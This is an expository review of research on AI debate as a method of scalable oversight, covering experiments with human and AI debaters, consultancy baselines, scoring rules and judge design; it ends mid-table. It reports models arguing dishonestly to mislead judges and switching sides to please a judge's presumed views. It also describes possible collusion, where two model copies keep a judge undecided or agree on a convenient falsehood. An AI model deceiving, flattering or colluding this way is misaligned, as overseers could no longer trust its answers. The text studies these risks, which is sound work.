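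Judges were right in 74 per cent of consultancies but still scored worse than someone who knew nothing. If they had given their chosen answer a probability of 74 per cent every time, they would have averaged about −0.83 before the penalty for length. They averaged −1.24, and the penalty for four rounds was at most 0.2, so misplaced confidence lost them at least another 0.2. A logarithmic score penalises such confidence heavily. A judge who gives the right answer a probability of 1 per cent loses 6.6 bits, which several good verdicts cannot make up for.

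### Scoring the debaters

Michael and colleagues ranked average scores on separate leaderboards for judges, debaters defending right answers and debaters defending wrong answers. Debaters defending wrong answers were therefore ranked only against each other. Debaters lost no points for extra rounds. If they had, a debater who expected to lose could have saved points by arguing badly and losing sooner.

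Scoring debaters by the logarithm of the judge's final probability discourages desperate gambles. Suppose the judge gives a debater's side a 10 per cent probability, and the debater could make a misleading claim that has a one-in-four chance of raising it to 50 per cent but would otherwise be exposed, lowering it to 1 per cent. If only winning counts, the debater loses nothing by trying. Under the logarithmic score, making the claim lowers the debater's expected score from −3.3 to −5.2.

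The equilibrium argument for honesty requires the two debaters' scores to be exact opposites, but here they are not. If the judge ends at 50 per cent, each debater scores −1, for a total of −2. If the judge ends at 99 per cent, the total is −6.7. Two debaters who cared about their combined score would therefore try to keep the judge undecided. The human debaters were unlikely to do this, because they could not see each other's names and were competing for places on a leaderboard, but two copies of a model might learn to do it in training. Subtracting the opponent's score from each debater's own would remove this incentive and still discourage the gamble.

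Lawyers in common-law countries face similar incentives. Each tries to win for a client, and the court hopes that the truth will emerge. Findley (2012), in *Adversarial Inquisitions*, argues that this works only if the two sides are roughly equal, which they seldom are in American criminal cases. Only the state has access to all the evidence from the crime scene, and defence lawyers often do no investigation of their own. Both sides can also keep much of their evidence secret until trial and then surprise the other with it.

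Michael and colleagues gave both debaters the same story, and an AI developer could have the same model argue both sides. A surprise argument is also less effective when the judge can grant another round for the opponent to answer it. But if the number of rounds is fixed, the last speaker can still save a surprise for the end.

The main legal alternative to adversarial debate is the inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate runs the investigation. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model the choice as a trade-off between the parties' better information and the magistrate's neutrality, and find that neither system is always better. Neutrality is harder to ensure when the investigator is an AI system. Michael and colleagues point out that an AI magistrate would need an incentive to seek the truth, which debate is supposed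 to provide.

### Where the verdicts went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, allowing more than one per session. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

| Cause | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
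| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side exploited a mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Debaters did not respond to each other | 21% | 0% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

A third of the debates that judges got wrong ended before anyone could answer the argument that had persuaded the judge. In one, about a story called "The Avenger", the question is whether the logical Robert feels anything about killing Peter in the opening scene. The honest debater quotes a tear running down Robert's cheek, and the dishonest one quotes Robert saying he does not understand emotions. The judge complains that the honest side relies on "early information" and ends the debate with 70 per cent on the wrong answer, scoring −1.7. The honest debater could have pointed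 out in a second round that the question is about the opening scene, and the penalty for that round would have been 0.05 bits.

A protocol could require another round after the opening arguments and after any change of side. Michael and colleagues also suggest rewarding correct verdicts more heavily. They add that the time and effort of judging another round may itself have discouraged judges from continuing, an effect they had not allowed for. If so, removing the penalty for extra rounds might not be enough.

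In 11 of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. Michael and colleagues find this hopeful because better debaters would miss less, though they acknowledge that better debaters would also lie more skilfully. Their dishonest debaters may also have overlooked winning strategies. Those mistakes are harder to spot, because a reader would have to invent the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

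The largest problem in consultancies was missing evidence: in 13 of the 25 that judges got wrong, the judge never got the crucial passage out of a dishonest consultant. Those 13 sessions are 13.5 per cent of all human consultancies, more than the 10-point difference in accuracy between consultancy and debate. This supports the suspicion of Elasky and colleagues that debate's advantage with hidden stories comes largely from an opponent who can produce the missing passage. The result gives much less reason to expect an advantage when the judge already has all the evidence but cannot follow it.

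### What the judge's questions could do

Michael and colleagues added judge questions after running pilot debates without them. In the pilots, debaters continued until both agreed to stop. They could not tell whether they had answered a point well enough and kept returning to it, while nobody addressed judges' basic confusions. Honest debaters also tended to stop too soon because, having read the story, they overestimated how convincing their case looked to someone who hadn't.

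A patient judge can defeat a dishonest consultant by asking questions. In a session on the story "Muck Man", the judge has to decide what the main benefit of becoming a "changeling" is. The consultant argues for superhuman powers, but the right answer is efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. Each quotation carries numbers marking its place in the story, so the judge can see that the consultant has quoted the text on both sides of a short gap. The judge repeatedly asks for the missing words until the consultant supplies them: "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". After nine turns from the consultant, the judge finishes at 90 per cent for the right answer, with a penalty of about 0.4 bits for the extra rounds. Michael and colleagues report that such successes were unusual.

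The participants collected tactics like this in regular feedback sessions. They advised judges to name the exact passages they wanted and to ask for samples from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided. Asking a consultant for evidence against the other answer worked better than asking for evidence supporting it, because a dishonest consultant could reply that no supporting evidence existed.

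In a forum post, *Debate helps supervise human experts*, habryka (2023) asked why dishonest consultants did not refuse to say anything. Silence should leave judges guessing and fool half of them, yet the actual consultants fooled judges only 40 per cent of the time. Silence would not work because the judge knows which answer the consultant is defending. An honest consultant has good reason to talk, so a silent one would reveal that the answer is wrong. The judge's ability to ask questions therefore puts pressure on a dishonest consultant even before the judge asks a probing question.

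### Why judges did not have to punish every lie

Irving and colleagues wanted any debater caught lying to lose. Michael and colleagues instead asked judges to report how likely each answer was to be the one marked correct. They did this partly because debaters sometimes misread the story, and a judge who cannot see the story may have trouble telling whether a debater has lied. They also wanted to see what standards judges would develop for themselves.

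Judges usually ruled firmly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, which sometimes hurt the honest side. In a debate about the title of "Jupiter's Joke", the honest debater said that some emeralds were hidden on Jupiter, when they were on Mars. The debater admitted to having read too quickly, and the emeralds' location had little to do with the title. The judge still cited a second "flat-out lie" as sufficient reason to give the wrong answer a 90 per cent probability.

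In another debate, about "Stalemate in Space", the debater defending the correct answer lies. The question is whether a telepath named Perat trusts Evelyn because she has fooled him. The debater has good evidence that she has, including a line that it was "not too difficult to elude the probe", but also invents a second woman to explain who shot Evelyn's father. The opponent exposes the lie, and the judge ends up 99 per cent confident in the wrong answer.

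In two of the 24 debates that were judged wrongly, the opponent caught the honest debater in a false statement. An automatic penalty would probably have led to more such losses, because any careless error would lose the debate. The case for a penalty is stronger in training, where it teaches a model not to risk false statements, and Michael and colleagues expect it to become more useful as debaters improve. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) suggested that judges could accept arguments only from debaters who follow agreed rules of good faith, which the opponent would help enforce.

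### GPT-4 as a debater

When GPT-4 argued, debate did no better than consultancy. The model used far less of its space for quotations than people did, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates was text it had already used, compared with 3 per cent for people. Judges also gave it lower marks for engaging with its opponent, 1.6 out of 5 compared with 2.5 for people.

When GPT-4 debated the question about Pashkov's arms sale, both sides opened with the same quotation about favouring disturbances near the United States and kept repeating it. The side defending the wrong answer volunteered that Pashkov had planted the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, a fact that the dishonest human consultant had withheld throughout the session. The judge called the argument "circular" and ended the debate with 65 per cent on the right answer.

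GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right in 87 per cent of consultancies where it defended the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent where it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that an unconvincing lie reveals the consultant's dishonesty, whereas an honest consultant who argues badly leaves the judge in doubt. When the dishonest consultant was human, judges were right only 60 per cent of the time.

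When people make the arguments instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rises from 78 to 84 per cent in debate and falls from 80 to 74 per cent in consultancy. Michael and colleagues see this as a sign that more skilled arguers make debate work better and consultancy work worse. The two changes add up to about 12 points, with a standard error of about 8, so chance could easily produce them. GPT-4 also differs from people in more than skill, because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest.

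Later work with language models gives this pattern some support. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in Khan and colleagues' work, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate. The finding that GPT-4 debates poorly is out of date. By 2024, human judges were reaching 88 per cent accuracy with Khan and colleagues' AI debaters.

### How firm the result is

The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04, so a gap at least this large would appear about 4 per cent of the time if the two were equally accurate. The counts are small enough that one more wrong verdict among the 154 debates would have raised the p-value to about 0.06. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0 to 21 percentage points. The difference in length is much more certain, with a p-value below 0.0001.

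The sessions were not independent either, because the same few people took part repeatedly and many debates shared a story or even a question. Michael and colleagues checked whether verdicts on the same story or question agreed more than verdicts in general, and found little sign of it. They also fitted a model that allowed for differences between judges, and debate still showed an advantage, with a p-value of 0.049.

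Neither check accounts for the order in which the conditions were introduced. Debates began in February 2023, but Michael and colleagues developed the consultancy condition only in June and added GPT-4 in July. By then participants had months of practice in judging human debates and almost none in questioning a consultant. The general practice could have improved results in the later consultancies, or unfamiliarity with the format could have worsened them, and there is no way to tell which mattered more. Some of the judges were also researchers who knew what the experiment was testing.

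Dan Valentine, who worked on the study by Khan and colleagues, reported in a comment that GPT-4 was also more accurate, and agreed with the human judges more often, when judging the human debates than the human consultancies. This suggests that debate transcripts contain better evidence, whoever reads them. But GPT-4 may have seen these public-domain stories in training, so its verdicts are a weak substitute for those of new human judges.

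Errors in the answer key also add noise. In one debate, on a story about doctors of the Red and Green services, both available answers were wrong. The debater assigned the option marked incorrect told the judge that both were wrong and quoted the real answer, medicine and surgery. The judge had to guess what the question's writer had in mind, put 60 per cent on "Unknown", and was marked correct.

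### Why it worked when shorter debates had not

Michael and colleagues credit the hidden story, the judge's questions and the open-ended length. The open-ended length probably matters less because it adds text than because debaters always had to assume that the judge might ask for another round, which would allow a reply. Human debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, not much longer than Parrish and colleagues' format of an argument and a rebuttal.

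Competitive debaters who received regular feedback also replaced freelancers who wrote alone, and the judges learned the right answer after every session. Some of the differences may have helped only in combination. For example, questions may help only if the judge cannot look up the answer, and extra rounds may help only if the debaters are good enough to use them.

The two experiments also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared full arguments with quotations alone, chosen by writers on both sides, and found that the arguments added nothing. Michael and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser, who was wrong half the time, and had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. The debaters' prose may therefore have added little in 2023 too, with most of the gain coming from having a second person choose passages from the story.

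An experiment could settle this by changing one feature at a time while keeping the story hidden and the debaters the same. That would be slow with people, since Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from pilots to final results. Later researchers have tested the effect of judge questions separately, using AI debaters.

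## AI debaters: rounds, judge questions and the choice of position

A language model can argue the same question many times under slightly different rules, so researchers can change one rule and hold the others fixed. The first large experiments of this kind date from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. Later studies have repeated some of their findings and shown that others apply more narrowly. The debaters in these experiments were not trained to debate and only received the rules in a prompt.

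### The hidden story, with models arguing

Khan and colleagues used QuALITY questions and hid the story from the judge, as Michael and colleagues had done. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. A consultant got 300 words per speech, so that judges read about the same amount either way. The AI judge was also GPT-4-Turbo.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
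|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5 per cent, so debate closed more than half of the gap between judging with no information and judging with the text. A year earlier, GPT-4 debates had done no better than GPT-4 consultancies.

Unlike the earlier debaters, those in 2024 wrote 16 drafts of every speech, and another instance of GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, picked the draft most likely to persuade a judge. In a tournament among 20 debaters of varying strength, more persuasive debaters gained a greater advantage from defending the right answer. Judges also reached more accurate verdicts when copies of a persuasive model debated each other.

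In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with human feedback already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so a dishonest consultant gains more from choosing among drafts than an honest one does. In a debate, the honest side can respond with better drafts of its own.

Later evidence for this effect is weaker. Kenton and colleagues compared one draft with the best of four and found no substantial change in judge accuracy. In their study, stronger debaters improved verdicts only slightly, and mostly on questions about a text hidden from the judge. They had the debater's own model choose the draft, whereas Khan and colleagues had used the judge's model. When Khan and colleagues used a different model to choose, persuasion and accuracy no longer rose together as clearly.

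Khan and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the live debates of 2023, by showing an AI judge the debaters' quotations without their arguments. The judge did much better with quotations alone than with both. It did worst with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a plot. The judge's accuracy therefore came mostly from verified quotations chosen by two opponents, and the arguments on balance helped the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find them more natural to read. They did not repeat the test with human judges, but 81 per cent of the human judges who answered a survey said that they relied mostly on quotations.

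### Questions with nothing hidden

If finding quotations explains most of the benefit, debate should help less when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Kenton and colleagues tested this with 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five had no article and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, so the debaters' only advantage was being more capable. The last set combined text with images.

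Gemini Pro 1.5 did all the arguing. Debate beat consultancy with every type of question, but its results against a judge answering alone were mixed:

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better than answering alone | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the debaters' equal | Better | Worse |

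Every judge did best when simply given the article. On the image questions, debate and answering alone were too close to separate.

The two middle rows matter most for oversight, since those judges were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them. They gained little or nothing from debate when nothing was hidden from them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging debates is unfamiliar to models tuned to answer questions directly, and that some training in judging would help. Judges' prior beliefs also complicate the comparison. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports mixed effects for AI judges after accounting for those beliefs.

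### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

In all these experiments, debate's advantage over consultancy depended on making the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that this makes consultancy an artificially weak baseline, because letting an AI system choose its side is usually a more effective way to get answers from it, even if the system can't be trusted.

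Under Roger's alternative, the consultant picks which answer to defend, and training rewards it for convincing the judge. After training, the user adopts its answer. Suppose a judge believes 90 per cent of arguments for true answers and 60 per cent of arguments for false ones. With random assignment, the judge is right 90 per cent of the time when the consultant defends the truth and 40 per cent of the time otherwise, which averages 65 per cent. A consultant free to choose would earn more reward by always defending the truth, even if it had no inclination to be honest, so its choices would always be right.

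In one of Roger's examples, the judge reads only Spanish, which the consultant does not know. A Spanish quotation that supports the truth convinces the judge, who learns nothing from any other quotation. If few of the texts are in Spanish, the judge has to guess in most debates. A consultant who chooses its side will still defend the truth every time, in case the judge can read the text. Training therefore averages over many verdicts instead of depending on one, as a single debate does.

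All of this requires true answers to be easier to argue for than false ones. If the two percentages were reversed, random assignment would give 35 per cent accuracy and the consultant's free choice would always be wrong. Khan, the lead author of the 2024 study, objected that there is no reason to expect truth to have this advantage without an opponent. A model can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a lay judge might accept either one alone, but in a debate the judge has to compare them. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better in practice with very capable models, but thought only experiments could show when the difference starts to matter.

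A researcher who had used random assignment defended it in the same discussion, partly because a judge can otherwise score well by deferring to a model that is usually right. Starting both protocols at even odds makes any information the judge gains easier to see. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that the problem with free choice is real. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose its position, it argued for the correct answer on over 90 per cent of a sample of school mathematics problems.

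Kenton and colleagues tried to approximate a free choice of position using their existing transcripts. They asked the debater model for its own answer to each question, then kept only the consultancies in which it had been assigned that answer. In debates, they treated the side defending that answer as the model's choice. Judges were much more likely in debates than in consultancies to notice when the model's own answer was wrong, but somewhat less likely to accept it when it was right. After questions from Roger, the researchers looked for bugs and corrected these results, so the exact differences reported in the first version are unreliable.

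*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) let models choose a position in order to win, which no model in that analysis did. The researchers used 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They first recorded which side each model favoured, then described a judge with the opposite leanings. For instance, a model that put duty above retribution would face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes. In both debate and consultancy, the models often switched to the side they expected the judge to prefer. Without a description of the judge, they rarely argued against their own view.

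Letting a debater choose its position therefore doesn't guarantee that it argues for what it believes. Free choice rewards honesty only when the judge finds honesty convincing, and a judge with known prejudices may reward dishonesty.

Carro and colleagues also report that models won more often when defending their own views, and take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge may have shared the models' views, which would have helped them win when defending those views, however well they argued. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and given no persona, yet when both debaters spoke at the same time, it picked the same side of a given question about 85 per cent of the time, whoever was arguing. When GPT-5 compared arguments without knowing who had written them, it rated those that went against the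 debater's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

Assigning positions also has a practical drawback. Khan and colleagues found that models told to defend a wrong answer often conceded. Such concessions will make debate look better than it is. Khan and colleagues reduced them by rewriting the prompt and using only the most tempting wrong answers.

### A critic who is allowed to agree

Elasky and colleagues removed assigned positions. In their proposer-critic debate, one model writes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, decides whether it is right, so the two may agree. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and the judge, who sees the whole problem, rules on whether the solution is correct. They compare this with a form of open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

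They measured the judge by macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying right solutions and a score for identifying wrong ones. A judge who approved every solution from a proposer with 60.8 per cent accuracy would have the same accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy in accuracy and macro-F1, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

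| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in accuracy | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 10.9 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 10.8 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 7.6 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 1.3 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 0.6 | 67% → 53% |

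The gains in the last two rows could be due to chance. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure the safer estimate. Using that figure, the gains on the first three pairings range from about 7 to 16 points. They came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

This result differs from the 2024 finding that judges who could see all the evidence gained little from debate. It shows that debate can help even when no evidence is hidden from the judge, and that it can beat a consultant that was free to choose its answer. It doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding, because the tasks, models and rules all differ.

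Elasky and colleagues propose that, for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better at this than the judge was when working from the solution alone. The judges also checked less often when there was a critic, and tended instead to summarise what the two sides had said.

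Five pairings are very few to base such a rule on. A random ranking would put the three successful ones on top one time in ten. Both conditions held for those three and failed for the other two, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either condition would be enough by itself. The successful pairings were also the most capable.

The judges' scores give another reason to doubt the second condition. In the successful pairings, they came within 3 points of the critic's own score, as they would if the judges simply adopted its opinion. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same researchers, reports that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because problems that fool the critic are probably harder. But the post concludes that judges were likely "just rubber stamping", even though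 they were instructed to verify the solution themselves.

In a comment there, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study of live debates, objected that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary, and that the set-up resembles a grader with some extra help. The researchers accepted the first point. Their critics had no reason to mislead anyone, so a judge who trusted them did well. In the adversarial case, the judge would have to resist a critic arguing for the wrong verdict, which this experiment doesn't test.

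Michael also worried that macro-F1 makes debate look better than it is, because it favours judges who say yes and no about equally often. The researchers calculated what random judges with the same share of approvals would score on the larger Qwen pair. Those scores differed by about 1 point, compared with the measured difference of 14 points.

The post adds three pairings on mathematics problems and counts debate as helpful on five of the eight pairings in total. That count depends on the comparison, since a consultant's speeches can make a judge perform worse. On mathematics, gpt-oss scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate here avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence but added no benefit of its own. Compared with judges who saw only the solution, debate gave a clear benefit on four of the eight pairings.

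### More rounds

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo judges became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo judges stayed about as accurate. Khan and colleagues still chose three rounds for their main experiment, because a debater needs the second to attack and the third to defend.

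Reducing debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. The choice between two turns and four also made no difference in a small test by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues on 100 school mathematics problems. When Elasky and colleagues removed both rounds of rebuttal, leaving only the solution and the critic's first assessment, scores did not measurably change for any of the three successful pairings. The judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99 per cent of cases.

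*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reported a somewhat different result when models debated whether a chatbot's response was harmful. It measured agreement with the correct labels using κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Most of the improvement came from the first round. Agreement rose from 0.57 without debate to 0.70 after one round, 0.71 after two and 0.73 after three, then slipped to 0.72 by the fifth.

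Several explanations are possible. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that, in theory, long debates help only on problems too complex for short ones, and school mathematics is not complex in that sense. The debaters may also have wasted their extra turns. When Khan and colleagues read the debates human judges had got wrong, they found the honest side had chosen poor quotations in 67 per cent of them and had failed to answer its opponent properly in 26 per cent. Debaters also often repeated quotations from earlier rounds.

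They also infer from the falling accuracy that dishonest debaters become more persuasive as a debate goes on, but their data are less clear. The model that selected the drafts rated the dishonest side's speeches as less likely to win with each round, and the honest side's as more likely.

Human judges seemed to want the later rounds. Of the 16 who answered the survey, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44 per cent said more than three rounds would be useful. They answered without a comparison of their accuracy after one round and after three.

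Like the 2022 studies with freelancers, these experiments test whether rebuttals expose lies but not whether they deter them, since models that have never lost reward for an exposed lie could not have learned from that penalty. Kenton and colleagues similarly note that trained models may learn to use later rounds to attack their opponent's earlier statements. The first evidence suggests that training does affect how useful extra rounds are. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that extra turns helped, and that they helped more when the judge was weaker.

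For labelling answers with untrained models, an opening argument and one independent criticism are usually enough, and they cost less.

### Speaking at the same time or in turn

If debaters take turns, the second can answer the first in every round and has the last word. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found a significant difference in accuracy between turn-taking and simultaneous speeches. But in Carro and colleagues' debates on moral questions, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of six match-ups between models.

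The results are compatible because a bias towards the second speaker may not show up in overall accuracy. If the honest debater speaks second in half of the debates, a judge with this bias makes fewer mistakes in those debates and more in the rest. The last word can also matter more on questions of opinion, since no fact can settle them.

The moral debates may still exaggerate the advantage of speaking second. One model chose the side it thought would suit an imaginary judge, and its opponent had to take the other. The real judge did not share the imaginary judge's leanings, so the first model often chose the weaker side. Where that model also spoke first, the second speaker would have been left with the easier side. Simultaneous speeches are the safer default because they avoid this problem without reducing accuracy, although they lose the theoretical benefit of letting a debater respond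 to a rival's opening answer.

### Questions from the judge

Michael and colleagues attributed part of their success in 2023 to the judge's questions. Khan and colleagues tested this by running debates with and without such questions. Human judges who could comment after each round were exactly as accurate as those who read a finished transcript. AI judges did slightly worse when another model asked questions during the debate. Elasky and colleagues found in a preliminary test that questions had no significant effect, and dropped them from their protocol.

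The human result surprised Khan and colleagues, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. The honest side left a judge's concern unanswered in only 5 per cent of the wrongly decided debates, so debaters ignoring the judge does not explain the result. More likely, each debater already had a strong incentive to raise what its opponent left out, so the judge's questions uncovered little. However, the test used only 47 questions and could have missed a benefit of a few points. It also allowed the judge two interventions and no extra rounds, so it did not test the open-ended questioning used in 2023.

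Questions should matter more in consultancy, where only the judge can challenge the consultant. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate over successive rounds of questioning, mainly because they grew less willing to believe dishonest consultants. But Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that a truthful model had less of an advantage over a lying one when their judge, GPT-4o-mini, could ask questions than when it only read a single argument. They conclude that conversation made this judge easier to manipulate. A weak AI judge may not ask questions that expose a liar, and each answer is another chance to persuade it.

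### Debaters who look for agreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models try to agree on the truth instead of trying to win. Two models start from different answers. In each turn, both try to identify the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

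The questions came from three sets of very difficult science and general-knowledge problems. The researchers kept 620 cases in which two models had disagreed on their own and exactly one was right. They compared the new protocol with debate, in which neither model could change its answer, and with two advisers who wrote without seeing each other's work.

| How the judge got help | Average accuracy |
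|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |

One of the two advisers was always right, so a judge guessing at random would have scored 50 per cent. These weak judges did no better than that after a debate, and they did worse than when the advisers wrote separately, without attacking each other.

The benefit of collaboration depended on the judge's ability. Jiang and colleagues compared judges at three levels of ability, using one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Collaboration beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest level, but was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse than debate for the two stronger levels. They suggest that watching two sides argue gives a capable judge information that an agreed answer conceals. The pattern is tentative because each average covers only one judge on each of three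 question sets, and results for individual sets varied by far more than 6 points.

The judge also had very little influence in the collaborative protocol. The advisers agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their answer at least 99.5 per cent of the time. The protocol's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on the advisers. Always accepting the answer of the better adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6 per cent, slightly more than the protocol did. But with the second pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, collaboration scored 67.6 per cent and the better adviser 64.9 per cent, so discussion sometimes improved on the accuracy of either model alone.

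Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where the advisers agree on a wrong answer, so the judge hears no dissent. The researchers assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason in good faith. The models did so because a prompt asked them to, and no training rewarded them for agreeing. If training did reward agreement, two copies of a model could earn the reward by settling on the same convenient falsehood. Irving and colleagues kept the debaters' rewards opposed to avoid this danger.

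## Who judges: lay people, experts, models and panels

Experiments with AI debaters have mostly varied the rules and the debaters. A protocol's accuracy also depends on who judges the debates, and one design choice is whether to use experts or lay people.

A direct test would show the same debates to lay people and experts and measure how much each judge gains from them. It would also record what each judge believed beforehand, because a physicist who knows what happens when floating ice melts will be right whatever the debaters write. The questions would have to be hard enough for experts to get many of them wrong unaided, which probably means using specialists slightly outside their own field. Physicists may also be better than average at following an argument, so everyone would need to take the same reasoning test to separate knowledge of the subject from skill at judging.

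Nobody appears to have run such a test on a debate protocol. Researchers leave expert judges out on purpose. Michael and colleagues paired non-expert judges with expert debaters because the debaters stood in for future AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as "sandwiching", in which the AI system sits between a lay person who supervises it and an expert whose answers are the standard for marking both.

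A judge's own knowledge can also make a method of oversight look better than it is. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants answered from memory when they could and otherwise accepted what the model told them. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will help expert judges less as models improve.

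### Judges and juries at the same trial

Courts provide the closest evidence on how trained and lay people decide after hearing the same dispute. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American trial judges how they would have decided cases that went to a jury. Judge and jury agreed on 79 per cent of personal injury verdicts, according to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*. Almost 50 years later, *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, by Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, found essentially the same rate of agreement in criminal trials as Kalven and Zeisel had.

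Many of the disagreements were not purely about facts. The encyclopedia article *Jury* attributes 34 per cent of the disagreements in Kalven and Zeisel's data to different conclusions about the facts, 21 per cent to different values, such as a broader view of self-defence, and 45 per cent to both. In a later sample of criminal trials, judge and jury agreed in 74 per cent of cases, and in nearly all the others the judge would have convicted where the jury would have acquitted.

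None of these figures measures accuracy. If judge and jury agree in 79 per cent of cases, the judge could be right every time and the jury 79 per cent of the time, or the other way round. Spencer (2006) developed ways to estimate a jury's accuracy from its agreement with the judge, without assuming that the judge is right. In the simplest case, both are right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, so they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 79 per cent then implies that each is right about 88 per cent of the time. Such estimates tend to be too high, because misleading evidence can lead both to the same wrong verdict, which raises agreement but not accuracy.

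The comparison also confounds legal training with group size, because a judge decides alone and a jury decides after a discussion. Legal training does not eliminate bias. *Man and machine* (2026) lists experiments in which jurors and professional judges anchored on irrelevant figures, saw past events as more predictable than they had been, or ignored base rates.

Experts may also bring habits that a debate designer does not want. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the same cases that professional judges and students had decided in earlier experiments. Like the students, the model followed the law more strictly than the professionals did. A debate protocol may need this strictness, since one proven flaw is meant to settle a debate. The experiment did not compare how well they established facts.

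### Judges who already hold strong beliefs

Most debate experiments use questions the judge has no opinion about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical ones. The researchers surveyed 650 people and selected 68 as judges. Half of the judges held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

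In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o spent three rounds arguing over whether a claim was true, and the judge could question them after each round. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer. The models could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false answer, but the judges saw only the arguments. Each condition had 448 sessions. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after the sessions.

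| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
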